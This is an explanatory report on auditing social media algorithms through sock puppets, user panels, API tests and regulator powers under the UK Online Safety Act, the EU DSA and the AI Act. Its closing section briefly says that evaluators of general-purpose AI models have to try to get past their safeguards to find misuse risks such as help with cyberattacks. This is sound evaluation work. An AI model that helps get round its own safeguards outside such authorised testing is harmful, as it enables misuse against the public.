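Platforms also try to detect and remove automated accounts. The TikTok researchers routed their traffic through residential internet connections and monitored the accounts continuously. An auditor can notice a ban, but if a platform recognised the puppets and showed them a cleaner feed, the auditor might wrongly report that children were safe.

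### Puppets that change the platform

A puppet's likes and views become part of the data that the platform uses to make recommendations. An audit with carrier puppets, which affect what other users see, therefore partly measures the puppets' own influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that on large platforms this is likely to be "an almost statistically irrelevant concern", because the puppets are far fewer than the users. It cites Sandvig and colleagues, who had not measured the effect. They wrote that how much false data an algorithm could absorb was an unanswered research question, but that the size of the platforms would probably resolve the problem.

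Puppets' share of all users is often the wrong measure of their influence, even though that share is negligible. TikTok has 169 million monthly users in the EU, so six puppets are about one in 28 million. But if a new video about an extreme diet has 40 likes, and 50 puppets with instructions to like diet videos all find it, it will then have 90. If the platform promotes posts that gain likes quickly, real teenagers may see the video, regardless of how many users the platform has.

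Puppets could also influence one another through collaborative filtering, because two accounts running the same script are more alike than most pairs of users. If one puppet happens to like a video, the platform could recommend it to the rest of the group. The accounts would then not be independent, although the sample-size calculation assumes they are.

The Institute's claim is therefore reasonable for a handful of accounts and popular videos, but not for obscure harmful posts, which a safety inspector may particularly want to find. The Institute does acknowledge that enough puppets could have a noticeable effect. An audit with 420 accounts might have enough. An inspector could check by running the audit with 20 accounts, then 200, and comparing the results.

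### How Ofcom has run its accounts

Ofcom has done research with fictional accounts, though its main published example is not a sock-puppet audit in the Institute's sense. For Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Online Services with Advertisement Functionalities* (2026), trained researchers operated the accounts themselves in October and November 2025 to examine Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Reddit, Google and Microsoft Bing. Ofcom told the platforms that the audit was taking place. The researchers invented names and dates of birth, recorded their screens and filled in a codebook of questions about each service's design. They avoided engaging with content.

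Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Services with Advertising Functionality* examined whether the design of seven platforms made fraudulent advertising easy. It reports that on four of them, advertisers could proceed to running advertisements after giving a phone number, email address or payment method, with no visible sign of further checks. All seven left multi-factor authentication off by default. The researchers never submitted an advertisement, so they could not see any checks that begin at submission.

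Ofcom excluded the content of the feeds from the study and did not train the accounts to resemble particular users. The method is closer to the mystery shopping that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority commissioned to investigate comparison websites. Ofcom's earlier *Behavioural Audit of Online Services* (2025), with fieldwork from December 2024 to January 2025, also examined design and found that platforms typically did not distinguish between adults and children at sign-up.

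Ofcom's newer plans are much closer to what the Institute proposed in 2021. In its *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, the regulator said that from that summer it would regularly use accounts of fictional 13- to 17-year-olds to observe what social media and video services recommend to them. Its researchers will run these accounts too. Platforms find it harder to identify accounts as bots when people run them, but people are slow. The invented audit above, enlarged to 210 accounts per group, would involve 84,000 videos, which would take 700 hours to watch at 30 seconds each. For this reason, Sandvig and colleagues expected that research assistants would not produce enough data.

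### Recording what real users see

A crowd-sourced audit collects data from real users instead of invented ones. The Institute's main example was Citizen Browser, a project by The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology. By the Institute's count, The Markup paid more than 2,000 American users of Facebook and YouTube to install a custom desktop browser, which recorded what the two sites showed them. An outside firm recruited the panel. The Markup used the data to build Split Screen, a tool that displays news posts and shows how exposure to them differed between groups, such as women and men or Trump and Biden voters.

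Citizen Browser was expensive. Besides recruiting and paying the panel, The Markup had to write separate code for several versions of Facebook's page and keep updating it as the page changed. In September 2021 The Markup reported that a change to the news feed was preventing watchdogs from gathering data.

The project also missed what people saw on their phones. If people who use Facebook on a computer differ from other users in income, race or gender, the results will be skewed, and recruiting more desktop users will not correct them. The TikTok audit has a similar gap because its sock puppets also used the desktop site.

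Privacy is another difficulty, because a panellist can consent to sharing a feed but the friends whose posts appear in it have not been asked. The Markup redacted users' data and did more work to comply with other countries' data protection rules before taking the project to Germany.

Citizen Browser had the same omitted-variable problem as the scraping studies. The Markup cautioned that its observations did not prove Facebook had chosen to target particular groups, because a person's friends and social networks also shape their feed.

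In a 2013 study that the Institute describes, Mikians and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the prices that 340 consenting users saw while shopping online. By comparing prices for the same product, they identified shops that charged some customers more than others. News feeds are harder to compare, because two people's feeds may have no posts in common. An auditor comparing prices would still have to rule out a price change between visits before attributing a difference to the shopper.

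Researchers can get closer to identifying causes by giving participants' browsers a task. Juneja and colleagues recruited 99 people to install an extension that ran 88 searches about the 2020 American presidential election on YouTube. It also opened 45 videos, split equally among those that supported, opposed or were neutral about false claims of election fraud, and followed the next five recommendations from each. The extension did all this simultaneously in the user's normal window and in a private window without their history. Search results were almost the same in both, but the chains of recommendations differed greatly.

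Because the two windows ran at the same time, the researchers could attribute much of the difference to personalisation, but they could not tell which part of a user's history was responsible. They also found that starting from a video that supported the false claims led to more misinformation than starting from the others, although the number of such videos was small.

### A panel run by the platform

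The Ada Lovelace Institute also suggests that a regulator could require a platform to run the panel itself. With users' consent, the platform would record what it showed them and report the results. The platform already has this data, so nobody would have to build a browser extension, and the records could include what users see on their phones.

As with data from an API, Ofcom would have to trust the platform to report accurately, or check the reports and the choice of users. The platform could also apply a narrow definition of harm, which Ofcom could prevent by labelling the posts itself. During the audit, the platform could improve its recommendations for panel members. To detect this, Ofcom could compare the panel with users whose identities the platform did not know, or secretly include some of its own accounts in the panel.

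### Combining simulated and real users

A regulator can use sock-puppet and crowd-sourced audits to check each other. For example, a crowd-sourced panel might show that teenagers receive more extreme-diet videos than adults. With a teenager's consent, the auditor could copy that person's viewing history into two new accounts, one with a stated age of 13 and the other 30. The auditor would first compare the younger account's feed with the teenager's own. If the feeds have little in common, the sock puppet is a poor substitute for the teenager. If they are similar, the auditor can compare the two puppets. If both receive the same share of diet videos, the stated age is probably not the cause, and the teenagers' own viewing or the accounts they follow become more likely explanations.

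The panel can also show whether a puppet's experience is common. Juneja and colleagues cite a crowd-sourced study of YouTube in which people with high levels of racial resentment saw more extremist videos, typically because they already subscribed to extremist channels. A puppet subscribes only to the channels in its script. An auditor can use it to see what YouTube recommends to someone with those subscriptions, but needs real users to find out how many people have them.

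## The report's recommendations and its influence on later law and audit proposals

A regulator can run simulated accounts or pay a panel of users without special powers, but it needs legal powers to look inside a platform or check its records. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore addressed most of its 2021 recommendations to legislators. It asked them to let regulators inspect platforms, with access to documents and staff, and carry out technical audits whenever the regulators thought it appropriate. The Institute mentioned monitoring separately because a power to conduct a single audit might not cover watching a platform over time. It also wanted regulators to have funding to hire data scientists and machine learning specialists.

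The report's other recommendations would let a regulator order a platform to undergo an audit by a firm the regulator had vetted. The regulator could also compel platforms to give data or APIs to academics and civil society groups, and fine platforms that disrupted independent audits.

The Institute had already made this case to Parliament in September 2021, when its director, Carly Kind, sent written evidence to the committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill. The Institute described all six methods and warned that some involved active monitoring, which the draft did not allow. It cited two recent disputes with Facebook. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, had shut down an Instagram monitoring project after what it called threats from the company, and Facebook had disabled access for New York University researchers studying political advertising. The Institute also proposed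 that citizens' juries, or review boards with members of the public, help define some harms, an idea that is not in the report's recommendations.

### What the two laws provide

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, and the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* became law a year later. The table compares the two laws with the Institute's requests. The DSA powers listed apply to the largest platforms and search engines.

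| Recommendation in 2021 | Online Safety Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit inspection powers | Ofcom can demand information (section 100), interview staff (section 106), and enter premises and conduct audits (Schedule 12) | The European Commission can inspect premises and demand explanations of algorithms (Article 69) |
| Technical audits and monitoring at the regulator's discretion | Ofcom can require tests and watch them remotely, if this is proportionate (section 100) | The Commission can monitor compliance and order access to databases and algorithms (Article 72) |
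| Independent auditors vetted by the regulator | Ofcom appoints, nominates or approves a "skilled person", and the platform pays (section 104) | The platform chooses and pays an independent auditor every year (Article 37) |
| Data for outside researchers | A 2025 law lets ministers make regulations on access | Vetted researchers can request data to study risks to society (Article 40) |
| Penalties for obstructing independent audits | Penalties for obstructing Ofcom or a skilled person | Platforms must not hamper the yearly audit, and can be fined for denying researchers data |
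| Skilled staff and resources | Platforms pay fees to Ofcom | The largest platforms pay fees to the Commission |

Section 104 is close to what the Institute wanted from vetted auditors. Ofcom can use it to investigate a possible breach, or to understand the risk of one at a platform that may be failing to comply. The platform and its current and former workers must help the skilled person. Ofcom says it will probably accept only people who are independent of the platform or can show they have no conflict of interest.

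Schedule 12 uses "audit" in a narrower sense than the Institute does. Ofcom must give at least 28 days' notice and can then visit the company's premises in the UK, inspect documents and have staff show it how a system works. It can interview only employees who are willing to talk, whereas section 106 lets it compel interviews during an investigation. Ofcom cannot use Schedule 12 to audit a platform with no UK premises, which is one reason it may prefer remote viewing.

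The UK did much less for independent researchers. The 2023 Act gave them no right to platform data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 let ministers make regulations requiring platforms to supply information for online safety research, but researchers gain only what those regulations provide. The penalties in the table would not have helped the New York University team either, because it was not working for Ofcom or a skilled person. The DSA offers researchers more, and in 2025 the Commission fined X partly for restricting their access to data.

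### How Ofcom can order a test

Under section 100, Ofcom can send a company an information notice, which legally requires it to supply or generate information. Ofcom could use one to find out whether a platform's software recognises posts that encourage suicide. The section does not explicitly say that Ofcom may order a test. In its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), Ofcom infers that power from the subsection on remote viewing, which refers to tests "of a kind required by a notice".

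Ofcom would normally send the company a draft notice and discuss the test's design with it. Ofcom might supply the test data itself through a secure file transfer, or tell the company how to select data from its own service, for example by taking a representative sample of users from certain age groups. The company's employees would run the test, preferably on a server reserved for testing software. They would usually send Ofcom totals, averages or percentages, without personal data.

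The proportion of harmful posts in the test data affects what share of the software's flags are correct. Suppose Ofcom supplies 10,000 test posts, of which 500 encourage suicide. The software flags 400 of the harmful posts and 100 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so it finds 80% of the harmful posts, and 80% of its flags are correct. Now suppose that only one in 1,000 posts on the real platform is harmful and the software makes errors at the same rates. In every million posts, it will flag 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,500 of the 999,000 harmless ones. It still finds 80% of the harmful posts, but only 7% of its flags are correct. To learn what share of the platform's flags are wrong, Ofcom would need to test a realistic mix of posts or adjust the result.

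Ofcom can also require the company, with at least seven days' notice, to let it watch a test or the ordinary operation of an algorithm in real time. Ofcom generally expects a video call with screen sharing to be enough. Its officials could ask questions and might record the session, but they could not operate the system.

Watching a test over a shared screen would make it harder for a company to rerun a failed test and report only the success, but it cannot prove that the software on the test server is the version that serves users. The same doubt applies to the code that X published. A test on the live service would be more convincing, though it could slow the service for users. Google asked Ofcom to rule out such tests on privacy and security grounds. Ofcom responded to the consultation in its *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* (2025), which kept live tests as an option for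 cases where a test server is unavailable or unsuitable.

Google also wanted Ofcom to use remote viewing only as a last resort, and the trade association techUK wanted it used only when absolutely necessary. Ofcom acknowledged that the power was novel, but said only that it would typically reserve it for more serious or complex cases. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned that remote viewing could put the security and resilience of a company's systems at risk. Screen sharing avoids some of that risk because Ofcom does not need an account on the company's systems.

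Ofcom does not expect to order open-ended or continuous tests, although it may repeat a test to check whether a company has fixed a problem. This is much less monitoring than the Institute asked for. In June 2026, Ofcom announced regular research with fictional teenage accounts, which is closer to what the Institute wanted.

A company that fails to comply with an information notice risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information is a crime. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager, who is criminally liable if the company commits an offence and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

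### Ofcom's notices to Meta, TikTok and X

In February 2026 Ofcom used section 100 to demand data from Meta, TikTok and X. The notices covered six kinds of information, including user numbers, content moderation, and appeals by UK users against moderation decisions, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom also wanted to know how many users had been exposed to harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

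The three companies challenged the notices in the High Court. *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) describes the case as the first legal test of the power. The companies argued that Ofcom was using section 100 to get around the limits of the Act's separate rules on transparency reports, which cover less information and could not have taken effect until June 2026. The court rejected the argument in October 2026. It held that the transparency rules are about publishing information, while Ofcom wanted this data for its own work and might not be allowed to publish it.

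TikTok also argued that Ofcom had decided by late 2024 that it wanted an in-house database and had looked for a justification afterwards. The court accepted that Ofcom may already have wanted the data, but found that it had kept an open mind and consulted the companies before issuing the notices.

The dispute was about data, but the ruling should also help Ofcom if it orders a test, because both powers come from section 100. A company would find it hard to argue that transparency reports can replace a test, though it could still object that a particular test was disproportionate. A test could also check the new figures. If a platform counts only the harmful posts its software has recognised, its estimate of how many users saw such posts will be too low, and a test with labelled examples would show roughly how much the software misses.

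Ofcom had used a related power, section 101, by February 2025. When a coroner investigates a child's death, this power lets Ofcom demand records of what the child saw on a platform and how the platform's algorithms contributed to that. These records can show what the platform actually recommended to a vulnerable child, while a sock puppet can show what it might recommend.

Ofcom may soon have more reason to order tests of recommendation systems. It said in its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) that it had publicly demanded that the platforms children use most make their feeds safer. To check whether a platform's feed had become safer, Ofcom could require the platform to run the old and new versions of its ranking system on the same sample of posts and users.

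### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU relies more heavily on auditors whom the platforms hire. Early on, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Getting under the hood of big tech* discussed three kinds of audit under the DSA, including the yearly one these auditors carry out, and found that none had a clearly defined standard method. It suggested the six methods in the Institute's 2021 report as a starting point.

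In January 2026, researchers who analysed the official audits found that they still used inconsistent methods and lacked technical depth when evaluating AI systems. The researchers proposed using what are in effect sock-puppet audits.

Better methods may not be enough if auditors have little reason to use them. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examined who would benefit from the audits that the DSA and the Online Safety Act require. They expected traditional auditing firms to take much of the work and warned that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines could displace more ambitious research.

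A platform that chooses its own auditor can favour one that asks few difficult questions. This criticism also applies to one of the recommendations of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had presented the market for independent auditors as an economic opportunity, citing a forecast that AI governance products and services would be worth $402 million worldwide by 2026. The Institute's proposal that the regulator vet the auditors would reduce this danger, and section 104 goes further by letting Ofcom itself appoint them. However, Ofcom does not expect to use that power often, while the DSA audits are annual.

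### Evidence of influence

The clearest evidence that the Institute's report influenced a later proposal is in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), where Meßmer and Degeling cite both the report and the 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues for their list of audit types. Meßmer and Degeling wanted to prevent "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. They proposed that auditors turn each broad risk in the DSA into a scenario they can test, then choose ways to measure it. For example, "harm to mental well-being" might become the claim that TikTok's main feed shows too many videos about self-harm to young adults in a personal crisis.

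They also added two types of audit. A document audit examines material such as transparency reports, terms of service and leaked files. The Institute had considered documents essential to an inspection but had kept them separate from its technical methods. An architecture audit examines how a platform's systems work together and what happens when the platform changes one of them.

Meßmer and Degeling's example of an architecture audit is Twitter's own study of the personalised timeline it introduced in 2016. Twitter had kept a control group of users without the new timeline, so its researchers could compare the reach of political posts in the two groups. They found that the algorithm amplified posts from the mainstream right more than posts from the mainstream left. None of the Institute's six methods lets an outsider run such an experiment, because only the platform can decide which users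 get which version of the timeline. The study measured amplification directly but did not explain why the algorithm favoured those posts. Meßmer and Degeling mention later research suggesting that people may have been interacting with right-wing posts to mock them.

The report's influence on the two laws is harder to establish. The report cannot have been the source of the DSA's main inspection powers, because the Commission's December 2020 proposal already included independent audits, data access, inspections and monitoring. The UK's draft Bill already provided for reports by skilled persons, and the Institute took the term from it.

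The Institute more plausibly influenced the remote viewing power in the 2023 Act, which lets Ofcom watch algorithms and tests as they run. In 2021 the Institute told Parliament that Ofcom needed to perform technical audits and monitor algorithms. But neither its letter nor its recommendations mention remote viewing, and the letter was one of many submissions to the committee, so the similarity does not show who persuaded the government.

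A 2022 paper on auditing algorithms by Ofcom and the UK's competition, data protection and financial regulators is also weak evidence of the report's influence. The regulators distinguished between governance audits, which check whether an organisation followed the right policies; empirical audits, which measure an algorithm's effects from its inputs and outputs; and technical audits, which examine its code and data. These categories resemble the Institute's, but the regulators credited Sandvig for their typology. The Institute had adapted its own list from Sandvig's work, so some overlap was likely whether or not the regulators used the 2021 report.

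### Inspecting general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act includes a similar power for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. API and source code access correspond to two of the Institute's methods, but this does not show that the report influenced the Act. AI researchers routinely test models through APIs, so legislators could have arrived at the idea without a report on social media.

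The API audit carries over best to language models. An inspector can send a model thousands of prompts and grade the answers, much as Gender Shades submitted photographs to commercial classifiers. The inspector would have to repeat each prompt, because the answers can vary. A chatbot may also have instructions and filters that the API does not apply, so a test through the API could miss a fault in the chatbot, or find one that the chatbot's filters would catch.

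A code audit reveals less about a language model than about an ordinary program. The code shows how engineers trained the model and how they run it, but most of the model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical values set during training, which no one can read like code. An inspector would learn more by running the model and examining its training data and instructions.

Sock puppets are useful for auditing chatbots that remember users or adapt to their age. An auditor could hold the same long conversation from accounts with different stated ages and compare the advice. Ofcom has announced research on AI chatbots and social media in connection with its duties under the Online Safety Act.

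Crowd-sourced audits could show what people ask chatbots and what answers they get, but the conversations may be more private than a news feed. Surveys have the same weaknesses as they do for social media. Scraping is the least useful method, because most chatbot conversations do not appear on a public page.

The audits in the 2021 report mostly examine what a system shows its users. An evaluator of a general-purpose model may also need to know what it could do for someone determined to misuse it, for example in a cyberattack. Ordinary users may never ask for such help, so neither a panel of users nor a typical sock puppet would reveal the danger. The evaluator has to try to get past the model's safeguards.

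The AI Act also lacks a right to data for researchers and civil society comparable to the DSA's, as Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*. They called for both groups to have access to data and models. The Institute had asked for much the same access to social media platforms in 2021.
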